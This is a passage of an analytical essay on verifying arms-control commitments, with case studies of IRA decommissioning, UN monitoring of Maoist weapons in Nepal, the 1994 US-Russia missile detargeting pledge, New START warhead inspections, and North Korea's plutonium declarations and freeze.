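The commissioners said they believed that the weapons "represent the totality of the IRA's arsenal", according to the full text in The Irish Times' *IICD report*. They could not count what was missing, so they compared their inventory with estimates of the arsenal's size that the security forces of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic had given them in 2004. The two forces' estimates agreed with each other, and the inventory was consistent with them.

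This comparison was better than relying on the IRA's declaration alone, because the estimates came from the IRA's opponents. But the estimates were ranges. Suppose, hypothetically, that the forces thought the IRA had between 800 and 1,200 rifles, and the commissioners counted 900. That count would fit the estimate even if the IRA still had as many as 300 rifles. De Chastelain added that some weapons had gone to breakaway groups and others were lost when the people who hid them died, so even a count below the range might have had an innocent explanation. Paisley said the commissioners had also told his party that the list they received had been revised, but would not say whether the numbers had gone up or down.

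De Chastelain had other reasons for believing the IRA. Much of the ammunition arrived loose, in odd sizes, as if people had collected it from many small hiding places. He had heard second-hand from the security forces that IRA members had been scouring the country for weapons. He also thought the discovery of a large hidden stock would wreck what the IRA was trying to achieve. Still, he admitted he had "no way of knowing for certain".

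The doubt became public within months. In January 2006 security sources in Northern Ireland told the IICD that some IRA members had kept weapons, including handguns, though apparently not in large quantities or with the leadership's approval. According to the *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, the commissioners consulted the Irish police, whose sources had produced no such intelligence. The IRA leadership then questioned its commanders, who said they had given up everything under their control. The commission concluded that, without evidence to the contrary, its September finding stood.

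This was a weak check, because a commander who had kept guns against orders was unlikely to admit it to the people who gave the orders. The commissioners also said that their September finding had always been qualified, because the IRA could not rule out that a few weapons had been lost. De Chastelain had mentioned lost weapons at the press conference, but the written September report did not include this qualification.

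The Independent Monitoring Commission (2006), a second body the two governments had created to report on paramilitary activity, published a different view on 1 February, the same day this report came out. It had received reports that the IRA had kept a range of weapons and ammunition, more than one would expect from lost caches or a few handguns for personal protection. The reports did not give precise types or amounts. The commission thought that if the reports proved true, the key question was how much the leadership knew.

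Paisley said the news confirmed that IRA disarmament was "nothing but a charade". Moriarty and Keenan, in *De Chastelain disagrees with IMC on republican weapons*, expected the confusion to delay political progress by months. In April the Independent Monitoring Commission judged that local members had withheld any weapons the IRA still had, against the leadership's instructions. That would fit both accounts, because the leadership had claimed to give up only the weapons under its control.

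In their April report, the monitors also said they had seen no sign of recent recruitment, training or targeting for attack, which an arms inventory cannot show. They judged that the IRA could no longer return to a military campaign without a significant period of build-up. If they were right, some members had broken the promise to give up all weapons, but the IRA had largely complied in practice. Paisley's party entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007, after Sinn Féin had also agreed to support the police.

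De Chastelain had told reporters in 2005 that the governments would receive the inventories once the whole process was over and that people would eventually be able to see for themselves. When the commission issued its final report in July 2011, it gave the governments no list, according to 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published*. Republican News' *Weapons and security bodies are decommissioned* (2011) reported that the commission left the records with the US State Department. The commissioners feared that publishing details could provoke attacks on groups that had disarmed and discourage them from handing over any weapons that turned up later. The public still could not compare the commission's count with the estimates it was supposed to match.

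## Nepal's locked weapons containers, 2006–2012

Inspectors visited a few of the IRA's arms dumps every few months. In Nepal, United Nations monitors lived beside a rebel army's weapons and watched them day and night, but a rebel commander kept the key to the containers. The rebels belonged to the Communist Party of Nepal (Maoist), which had taken up arms against the state in 1996. Neither side had won by April 2006, when mass protests ended the king's direct rule and led to a ceasefire. In November the Maoists and an alliance of seven parliamentary parties signed a peace accord that promised an elected assembly to write a new constitution.

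The accord and the more detailed Agreement on Monitoring of the Management of Arms and Armies, which was signed on 8 December 2006, together required the Maoists to lock up their weapons in the camps where their fighters would live. The accord did not call for disarmament, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* entry. The UN Mission in Nepal (UNMIN), which the Security Council set up in January 2007, monitored both armies.

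### One lock instead of two

In the summer of 2006, a UN team led by the diplomat Staffan de Mistura had discussed a stricter system with the two sides. Weapons would be kept in double-key storage, like the dual-lock stores in Krajina, and UN monitors would hold the keys to the second set of locks.

Pradhan reported in *Mission (partly) accomplished* that the Maoists first accepted this but then insisted that the Nepal Army follow the same rules. The government and the army refused. A senior official said that in other countries the rebels had disarmed but the legitimate force never had. Deb Gurung, a Maoist negotiator, said his side would not accept a system "that separates only us from our arms". De Mistura went home without an agreement.

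In November the two sides agreed to put a single lock on each container and let each side's commanders keep the keys to their own, according to RAOnline, a website that collected news from Nepal. The army had rejected equal treatment in the summer, and probably accepted it now because it no longer had to give anyone else a key. The single lock also eased the commitment problem, since neither side had to make itself defenceless before it could trust the other, but it left the monitors with no power to refuse either side access to its weapons.

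### What the monitors could see

In February 2007, according to UNMIN's head in *Statement of Ian Martin, Special Representative of the United Nations Secretary-General* (2007), the containers had shelves and a complete inventory. UNMIN supplied the lock for each one, and the commander of the main camp held the key. Monitors lived close by at all seven main camps and inspected the containers with a Maoist representative present. Only the camp in Chitwan then had a surveillance camera, floodlights and an alarm wired to sirens, but by April all seven had electronic surveillance.

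Monitors could use the inventory to work out whether a particular rifle was missing, and the cameras and alarms would show almost at once that someone had opened a container. This gave UNMIN continuity of knowledge about the stored weapons. But a commander with a key could have the door open by the time the siren sounded, which left no time to stop him. The most UNMIN could do was warn the Nepal Army that the Maoists were rearming. The equipment also didn't help monitors find weapons that had never entered a container.

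The Nepal Army stored 2,855 weapons at a barracks in Kathmandu in April 2007, as many as the Maoists, of equivalent types and under the same monitoring. Registration teams attached a barcode to each weapon and placed them all in 14 containers, according to UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*.

The two sides locked up the same number of weapons, but the Maoists gave up far more of their fighting power. They had locked up 82 per cent of the weapons they registered. *The Last Briefing by Ian Martin* (Martin 2009) puts the army's standing strength at 95,753, so even if the army owned only one weapon per soldier, it had locked up about 3 per cent and kept almost all its ability to fight. The Maoists mainly gained recognition as an equal party, which they had demanded since the summer.

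Ten joint teams investigated complaints. Each had a UN leader, a monitor from the Nepal Army and a monitor from the Maoist army. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2008) lists 71 investigations by 20 December 2007, ten of them still open. Each army had its own observer at the scene, whereas unionists in Northern Ireland had to take the commissioners' word for what they saw. The teams' findings went to the Joint Monitoring Coordination Committee, which UNMIN chaired and on which both armies sat. The committee worked by consensus, so either army could block a ruling against itself.

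### Weapons outside the containers

The Maoists had registered 3,475 weapons by April 2007. They put 2,855 in storage and kept 524 for guarding the camps and 96 for protecting their leaders, so about 18 per cent of the registered weapons were never locked up. UNMIN knew what the guards' weapons were and where they belonged, but a guard could walk away with one without opening a container.

In August 2009, armed fighters left a camp in Kapilvastu district. According to The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN's monitoring doubtful* (2009), Rakam Chemjong, the minister for peace and reconstruction, said that so many had never left with arms before and that the incident showed UNMIN's monitoring was ineffective. If the fighters took guards' weapons, the agreement was at least partly at fault, because it had let the guards keep them.

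Undeclared weapons were a harder problem. Martin said that UNMIN "is not and will not be in a position to state" whether the Maoists had registered all their weapons. The Nepal Army provided a partial check by supplying a list of 3,430 weapons that it said the Maoists had taken from the security forces. UNMIN had registered 3,428 weapons by then, and Martin reported that the types corresponded closely.

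The near-identical totals are less reassuring than they look because UNMIN's figure included 233 home-made weapons and 55 locally made mortars, which presumably did not come from the state's armouries. At most 3,140 of the registered weapons could therefore match the army's list, so at least 290 weapons on that list were unaccounted for. The 47 more that UNMIN registered by April could have closed only part of the gap. The Maoists may have lost or broken the rest in ten years of war, so the shortfall does not prove that they hid any. They also registered AK-47s, a type the security forces did not stock, and no list could show how many more they had bought.

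Reports soon appeared that the Maoists had kept arms and fighters outside the camps. Maoist leaders told Martin in a meeting that the reports were incorrect, and UNMIN asked for further clarification, according to UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms*. UNMIN also promised to investigate any report of unregistered weapons, but its teams needed someone to tell them where to look.

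### The inflated count of fighters

The agreement also limited the camps to fighters who had joined the Maoist army before the ceasefire of 25 May 2006 and were at least 18 on that date. The Maoists had reason to declare too many fighters, because the negotiators had informally understood that a significant number of them would join the Nepal Army. Inspectors usually worry about the opposite, that a party will declare too little.

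By April 2007 UNMIN had registered 31,152 people, which the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2007) described as far more than expected. UNMIN's teams then interviewed the registered fighters in confidence, finishing on 23 December. They verified 19,602 and disqualified 2,973 as minors and 1,035 on other grounds, according to DPA's *UN Nepal mission rejects criticism over Maoist verification*. A further 8,640 never came for an interview. These four groups total 32,250, which is more than the April count, so the Maoists must have put forward more people after April.

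On 2 January 2008, ten days after the interviews ended, the Maoist leader Pushpa Kamal Dahal, known as Prachanda, spoke to his troops at the camp in Chitwan. A Kathmandu television channel broadcast a recording of the speech 16 months later. Nepalnews' *Video shows Dahal admitting real strength of PLA not more than 8,000* (2009) dates the first broadcast to 4 May 2009, but the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2009) says stations began broadcasting it on 5 May.

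In the Nepalnews translation, Prachanda told the troops that their strength had been "somewhere between 7,000 and 8,000". He said that if the party had reported this correctly, verification would have cut it to about 4,000, but the leadership reported 35,000 and ended up with about 20,000. "You and I know the truth, but why should we tell it to others," he added. In the BBC's translation, reported by Khadka in *UN mired in deepening Nepal row*, Prachanda gives the same four figures and says that "we deliberately inflated the registration figure". Maoist politicians confirmed that the recording was authentic, according to *Nepal Maoists say they recruited 23,000 rebels after truce*.

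Prachanda did not deny giving the speech. At a press conference on 6 May, he said the lower figure covered only the force under the party's central command, and that with regional forces and local militia the total was about 100,000, according to The Himalayan Times' *Prachandagate tape not relevant* (2009). He also told Karin Landgren, Martin's successor as head of UNMIN, that the speech was meant to raise morale at a time of extreme uncertainty.

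The first explanation is hard to reconcile with his remark about a truth that outsiders should not hear. The second is more plausible, since a leader talking to his own soldiers may exaggerate how cleverly he has fooled the other side. But other evidence supports the recording. Months before the broadcast, Martin had told the Security Council that the Maoists brought thousands of new recruits into the camps. According to Nepali Times, another Maoist leader, C. P. Gajurel, had claimed that the force grew from 10,000 to over 37,000 after the party entered mainstream politics.

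If Prachanda was right that the wartime army had 8,000 fighters, at least 11,600 of the 19,602 verified fighters had not belonged to it. The interviews still disqualified about 4,000 people, and many of the 8,640 who stayed away may have done so because they expected to fail.

UNMIN replied that it had applied the two criteria the parties gave it. The parties had decided that a fighter did not need to have a weapon, and they accepted a Maoist army identity card as proof of service. Landgren added that the joint committee, which included the Nepal Army, was satisfied with the result and signed off on it, according to myRepublica's *'It's not a moment for business as usual'*.

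This defends UNMIN's conduct well but gives little reason to trust the number of fighters it verified. The Maoists issued the identity cards, so a recruit who joined in July 2006 could qualify if he had a card and a convincing story about joining in April. Requiring a weapon would have been harder to cheat, because there was only one registered weapon for every five or six verified fighters. It would also have been a cruder test, excluding real fighters who had shared a rifle.

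The count therefore appeared to meet the terms of the agreement, but it probably failed to separate the wartime army from people who joined for the peace. The Nepali Congress, the main opposition to the Maoists, demanded a recount. Landgren asked whether it was productive to reopen a process that all sides had accepted in 2007, and a UNMIN official said the mission would count again if the parties agreed. The parties could hardly have agreed without the Maoists, who stood to lose from a recount.

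### Breaches with few consequences

By Martin's account, the Nepal Army also broke the agreement, which banned both armies from recruiting unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The Maoists broke this rule first, by filling their camps with recruits. In mid-2007 they complained that the Nepal Army was recruiting as well. The army said it was only filling vacancies, which it did not consider a breach. But it had asked for exactly this exception during the negotiations, and the Maoists had resisted it, so the dispute is hard to see as an honest difference over the word "recruiting". A record of the negotiations can sometimes expose a convenient reinterpretation that the text alone would permit.

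This round of recruitment went ahead. The joint committee could not reach consensus, so Martin wrote to tell the prime minister that the army was in breach. In November 2008 the army advertised for recruits again. When the defence ministry ordered it to stop, the army reportedly answered that the process was almost complete.

By then the Maoists had won the election and Prachanda was prime minister. In May 2009 his government dismissed the army chief, partly over the recruitment of some 3,010 soldiers. This was the only serious attempt to punish a breach. The president told the general to stay, and Prachanda resigned as a result.

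Breaches by the Maoists had little effect either. The agreement required the discharge of the 4,008 people UNMIN had disqualified, but in July 2009, a year and a half after the interviews, the UN was still calling for it. In April 2010 a Maoist commander was found travelling with a hand grenade. UNMIN had no power to discipline him. It condemned the "reckless risk to life" and called on the Maoists to cooperate with an investigation and discipline him, as UN News reported in *Nepal*.

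### What kept the containers shut

For more than four years, the Maoists could have emptied the containers and gone back to war on any day. They never did, largely because of what they gained by locking up their weapons. Prime Minister Girija Koirala had said the interim constitution would not come into force until the Maoists put their arms under UN supervision, according to Security Council Report's *January 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007). Registration began in mid-January 2007, the constitution took effect on the 15th, and Maoists took seats in the interim parliament. On 1 April, with their weapons in storage, they received five of the 22 cabinet posts. Martin said that Nepal's politicians, not UNMIN, had to judge whether the monitoring was good enough to let the Maoists into government.

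Cabinet posts cannot fully explain the Maoists' restraint, because they left the government in September 2007, for more than three months, and again in May 2009, without reopening the war. Both times they hoped to place thousands of their fighters in the national army, and the first time they still had an election to contest. But they also kept the option of returning to war. In the leaked speech, Prachanda said that money meant for the camps would help the party prepare for an "ultimate revolt". If he was serious, the stored weapons were the kind of insurance that Fearon describes.

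Monitoring itself probably helped. Martin told the Security Council that the parties had repeatedly failed to carry out their commitments, and that the joint committee was the only implementation body that had met regularly. Nobody monitored the Maoists' promise to return seized property, for example, and it remained a constant source of dispute. The parties had turned down a UN offer in late 2007 to help with such commitments.

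Yet both armies broke the ban on recruitment, which UNMIN also monitored. A breach of the containers would have been obvious. An army could call its recruits replacements, but a commander could not have explained away carrying 400 rifles out past a camera. He would also have alarmed the other army, which still had most of its own weapons. The monitors thus made it easier for each side to keep a bargain it already had reasons to keep. They had the most influence in early 2007, when Koirala needed something to show before he could share power.

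This was a much lighter guarantee than Walter thought such settlements need. UNMIN had 186 arms monitors at full strength and no force that could punish either side. *Virtues of a narrow mission* argues that a more prominent UN role would likely have backfired by provoking Nepali nationalists and opposition from India. That may be true of Nepal. According to the UK government's *Nepal case study*, India had its own influence over the parties there and had encouraged the Maoists to enter mainstream politics.

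The UN had meant the storage as a temporary measure to build confidence before the election, but it outlasted the mission. Brubaker's *Breaking the Mold* (2021) found that UNMIN lost the support of an influential part of Nepal's traditional political elite. The mission left in January 2011. The Maoists still had the keys, and on 31 August they agreed to give them to monitors from a committee of Nepali parties, according to ShareSansar's *Maoists agree to hand over keys to arms containers*. The president of the Nepali Congress asked for the weapons too, and Prachanda said that would be difficult to decide immediately but promised them in a month and a half. The handover took until April 2012, when the Nepal Army took over the camps and the containers, and the Maoists could no longer take those weapons back.

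## The 1994 promise not to aim nuclear missiles, and why it could not be checked

At a summit in Moscow in January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton of the United States and Boris Yeltsin of Russia announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their long-range nuclear missiles, so that by 30 May none of them would have a target. According to the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, the two countries would then no longer "operate nuclear forces, day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Either country could break the promise with a computer command. No camera would have recorded it, unlike in Nepal, where a Maoist commander had to open a container in view of a camera to take back his weapons.

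That afternoon, an American official told reporters that neither arsenal was now aimed at any country, although the deadline was more than four months away (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official*, 1994). The official also claimed that the measure strengthened control against accidental or unauthorised launches. There would be no verification, and when a reporter asked whether the Russians had objected to it, the official replied that "the issue didn't really come up".

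### What changed inside the missiles

A long-range missile steers by a guidance computer, which needs the coordinates of a target. Detargeting changed the data in this computer but not the missile, its warheads or its crew. The American military removed the targets from newer missiles, such as the land-based Peacekeeper and the submarine-based Trident II. The older Minuteman III's computer could not run without a target, so the military gave it a point in the open ocean. Vladimir Kozin, an arms-control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, said in The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* that the Russian armed forces would remove the flight programmes from all their strategic missiles.

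Both the American official and Kozin said that crews could restore the targets within minutes. Bruce Blair (1997), a specialist in nuclear command affiliated with the Brookings Institution, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* that Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left their wartime targets in memory. He said the Russian General Staff could re-aim every missile in a silo at the United States in ten seconds from its command posts, using a computer network called Signal-A. He thought American missiles could be ready just as quickly.

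Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian defence journalist, gave a third account in The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*. He believed Russian missiles normally received their targets along with the launch signal, so Russia probably had very little to remove. He also expected the Minuteman III to take a while to re-aim. These three well-informed people disagreed about basic features of the same missiles, and no outsider could examine one to check. Blair said nobody knew for sure what Russia had done. In September the two presidents declared only that "important steps" had been taken, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (1994).

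### Counting the warheads on one missile

The New START treaty, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited things that inspectors could see. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the two sides had counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. New START required them to declare the actual number on each missile, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) explains.

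The two governments regularly exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and notified each other when they moved any. Each government put a unique identifier on each of its missiles and bombers, and was not allowed to change it. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite.

Each side could then check the other's data with up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons ("Type One") and eight at places that held non-deployed ones ("Type Two"). By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, had told the Senate that the ability to uncover discrepancies would deter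 cheating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

Suppose an American team wanted to check one missile in a Russian silo, for which Russia had declared four warheads. The team told its hosts which base it would visit within four hours of landing. At the base, it chose the missile, and escorts drove the team to the silo. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* includes a precaution against escorts taking the team to the wrong silo. An inspector and an escort used a satellite receiver to take a position reading, which had to match the silo's declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. Russia supplied the receiver, but the inspectors had already tested it at known points and sealed it in its case. They could also read the missile's identifier, which Russia had to repeat on or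 near the launcher.

In the procedure the two countries used for such inspections, the crew could then detach the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and remove it from the silo. The inspectors first checked that the transport vehicle did not already hold another front section. Two of them could also look into the silo for up to a minute to check that nothing had been left behind.

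The hosts covered their warheads before the inspectors counted them, to keep the design secret. A cover might also hide an extra warhead, so under START I the two sides examined the covers too. Russian inspectors had 15 minutes to view the cover for the Trident II and then watched American staff measure it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Russia agreed to similar measurements, and to seals, for the covers on its SS-25 missiles.

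If the escorts said that an object on the front section was not a warhead, they could show this with a neutron detector. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so a real warhead should register. If the inspectors still counted five warheads where Russia had declared four, they could ask for a photograph of anything in dispute and record the discrepancy in their report, but they had no power to remove the fifth warhead.

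Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but inspectors were more likely to catch larger violations, which mattered more. If a hypothetical state with 300 missiles secretly put one extra warhead on 30 of them, inspectors choosing at random would find at least one overloaded missile in about two years out of three. If the state overloaded only three missiles, they would find one in about one year out of ten, but three extra warheads would matter little beside the 1,550 allowed. Both countries announced that they had met the limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

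### A setting and a physical state

Warheads are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. A removed warhead leaves an empty place on the missile and has to go somewhere. Putting it back takes a crew, a vehicle and an open silo, which a satellite or a later inspection may reveal. A target, however, is only a set of numbers in a computer's memory. A missile aimed at Chicago looks exactly like one aimed at the Atlantic, with the same kind of silo, the same warheads and a crew on duty around the clock.

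On the day Clinton and Yeltsin announced detargeting, the Moscow summit also produced a promise that could be checked. Ukraine agreed to take all 460 warheads off its 46 SS-24 missiles within ten months. Reporters doubted this too, because Ukraine had made similar promises before. The White House official could point to the 120 warheads Ukraine had already removed from 20 older missiles, but had no comparable physical evidence for detargeting.

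Letting inspectors read the guidance computers would have done little to solve the problem. They would have had to trust a display on the host's own equipment, and even an accurate reading could have been out of date seconds later. The reading might also have exposed war plans, because each Russian missile, according to Blair, stored several targets. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is especially bad here, because inspectors would learn military secrets and gain almost no assurance.

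Kozin thought verification was difficult but attainable. He described a proposal to fit the missiles' computers with counterfeit-proof tags that the other side could check by satellite. Continuous checks would at least keep the readings from going out of date, although Kozin conceded that the tags would hardly work on submerged submarines. But a tag may show that a computer is the original one without showing what is in its memory. The same problem arises in proving which AI model is running. If Blair was right, even a perfect monitor would have given only ten seconds' warning, too little to respond.

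### Whether the promise was worth making

The objection to such a promise is that it is worthless because nobody can catch a party that breaks it, so p is zero in the deterrence inequality. Blair called the steps "entirely cosmetic and symbolic" and thought they had misled people into believing that the missiles no longer posed an immediate threat. Both governments had claimed to be keeping the promise without any inspections to confirm it.

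Defenders could reply that detargeting was never meant to stop a deliberate attack. The American official called it a "confidence-building measure". It might make an accident less deadly and show that neither side expected a war.

Some evidence supports the claim about accidents, but mainly for American missiles. Even Blair, the measure's harshest critic, agreed that an American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean. A Russian one, he said, would automatically switch back to its main wartime target at the moment of launch. Felgenhauer had welcomed the agreement because the Russian government might lose control of a weapon, but if Blair was right, the agreement would not help in that case. It would also do little against an unauthorised American launch, because the people responsible could re-aim the missile first. All of this rests on descriptions of how the guidance systems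 worked, since nobody could test it with an accidental launch.

Detargeting also did little to reduce the danger from false alarms. In January 1995, less than eight months after the deadline, Russia mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack. Blair testified that the alarm set off an emergency conference with the president and activated the suitcases that Russian leaders use to authorise a nuclear launch. Russian procedures allowed about 15 minutes to detect an attack and fire back, and re-aiming the missiles would have taken ten seconds of that.

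The claim about intent has weaker support. A government planning an attack could have made the same promise just as easily, so the promise alone was weak evidence of either side's intentions. The talks behind it were probably more informative. American and Russian defence officials had explained to each other in detail how they would detarget their missiles, which the White House official called "astonishing". A hostile government would have had more reason to avoid those conversations. But this is evidence for the value of the talks, and the official gave no evidence that the promise itself had changed what either side believed.

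The US war plan still included options for striking Russia years after the 1994 promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study*. Kristensen, a nuclear-weapons analyst, reported that President Vladimir Putin and the head of Russia's missile forces had suggested that Russia might target the missile defences the United States planned in Europe. Governments evidently use targeting to send messages, and a friendly message is as easy to withdraw as to send.

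### After the inspections stopped

A promise about physical objects also becomes hard to check once inspectors lose access. The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia promised to stay within its limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Coe and Vaynman describe much the same fear of exposure, although Putin may also have wanted to punish the United States for arming Ukraine.

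Without inspections, the United States was much less able to judge whether Russia was keeping to the treaty's warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Inspectors could have tested that suspicion by opening a few missiles. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, President Donald Trump said it was "being grossly violated". That charge was much stronger than the assessment supports on warhead numbers, although Russia had plainly refused the inspections.

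In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. This would have replaced a promise that inspectors could check with one closer to the 1994 promise, although adding warheads to missiles takes longer than changing their targets. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired without an American response, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The White House press secretary answered "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to the old terms.

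As of December 2026, nothing had replaced the inspections. The American and Russian armed forces agreed in February to resume high-level talks, but talks do not allow either side to inspect the other's missiles. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on arms control (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American and Russian satellites can still count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile, and the treaty's ban on interfering with such monitoring has also lapsed.

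## North Korea's sealed reactor fuel, 1992–2003

Plutonium leaves traces that inspectors can find, unlike an old target in a missile's computer. In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bound it not to make nuclear weapons, but its agreement to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material took effect only in April 1992. That year the IAEA found traces of plutonium at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, that contradicted the government's account of its work.

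In its declaration to the agency on 4 May, North Korea listed a small reactor, in operation since 1986, and a building it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Its officials said the laboratory had separated plutonium just once, in the spring of 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), this produced about 100 grams, which is too little for a bomb.

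### What the isotopes showed

While a reactor runs, neutrons turn some of its uranium fuel into plutonium-239, the form best suited to weapons. If the fuel stays in longer, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241. The share of plutonium-240 therefore shows roughly how heavily the reactor irradiated the fuel. In reprocessing, workers dissolve the fuel rods and chemically separate the plutonium. A little plutonium always ends up in the waste.

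If North Korea had reprocessed a single batch of rods, the plutonium in the waste should have had the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium it showed the inspectors. The share of plutonium-240 differed, so some of the waste must have come from other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer, or more intensely, than North Korea claimed, which also implied more plutonium.

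Another test gave dates. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, half of it in about 14.3 years, and purifying the plutonium removes the americium. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the plutonium-241 that remains, the time since purification is

t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R) years.

The inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle fresh plutonium. The samples suggested that workers had purified plutonium on separate occasions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The inspectors could date the work from the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, which rises after purification. Hypothetical ratios of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, for example, would mean that workers had purified the plutonium about one, two and three years earlier.

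North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. It supplied few operating records to support these claims. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought the explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. The officials were probably right, since mixing in a waste tank would not change the age of plutonium dust in a glove box.

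The chemistry showed that the declaration was false, but not by how much. The undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms", according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The amount depended largely on how much fuel, if any, North Korea had unloaded in 1989, when the reactor was shut down for 70 to 100 days. Albright calculated that it could have unloaded between half and all of the fuel in that time, containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. He estimated that it might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. The CIA had reached a similar figure, but Albright warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

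Inspectors had two ways to find out. One was to sample waste at two undeclared sites. Fischer (1997) says in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that North Korea had disguised these sites with trees and other camouflage. North Korea refused access, calling them military installations. When the IAEA formally demanded access in February 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

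The inspectors could also examine the fuel still in the reactor. A rod that had been there since 1986 should show more irradiation than one loaded into the same position in 1989, so they asked for a few hundred rods from known positions. In May 1994 North Korea worked around the clock and unloaded almost the whole core in less than a month. It offered to let the IAEA sample the rods afterwards, when nobody could tell which position each had come from.

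This destroyed most of the evidence. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) still treats the 1989 unloading as an open question. Its method compares isotope ratios in the mixed waste with those each possible history would have produced. It picked the right history in both tests, but the waste was simulated, and inspectors would still need access to the real tanks.

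### Frozen in place

The United States began seeking sanctions in June 1994, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and talks resumed. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, whose text appears in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

North Korea would freeze its small reactor, the reprocessing plant, the plant that made fuel rods and two much larger reactors under construction. In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern reactors less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in the meantime. It would dismantle the frozen facilities only when the new reactors were complete.

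North Korea did not have to help the IAEA check the 1992 declaration until a significant portion of the new reactors was complete, which Fischer says people took to mean at least five to seven years. According to Fischer, Washington could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not accept North Korea separating more.

The most dangerous item at Yongbyon was the fuel unloaded in 1994. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2003), its approximately 8,000 rods were thought to hold 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons. The rods' magnesium casing breaks down in moisture, so they could not stay in a storage pond indefinitely, which gave North Korea a technical argument for reprocessing them. Packing the rods into cans removed that argument. The IAEA told its members in 1999 that this work was nearly finished by March of that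 year.

### Seals, cameras and what they left behind

The IAEA put its wire-and-disk metal seals on equipment and stored material. It also installed 15 cameras, which ran day and night and could record what somebody did after breaking a seal. It kept inspectors at Yongbyon in teams of two, usually for two weeks at a time. The inspectors announced most visits the evening before, but could carry out a surprise inspection within an hour.

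North Korea still had the rods, the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the staff who knew how to run them. In May 1998 it asked the IAEA to detach some seals at the reprocessing plant so that its operators could do maintenance, which suggests that it wanted to keep the plant working. Albright had estimated that the plant could process a full core in as little as three and a half months. Kerr (2002), in *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the time needed to recover enough plutonium for about six weapons at six months. The breakout time was therefore a few months, far longer than the ten seconds Blair gave for re-aiming a missile.

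*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), by the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, reported that inspectors could say with confidence that the frozen plants were idle. But North Korea would not let them monitor its liquid nuclear waste, which could have settled how much plutonium the country had produced. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 July, 1998* (1998), North Korea also refused to disclose where it had put components meant for the unfinished reactors.

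### Enrichment outside the freeze

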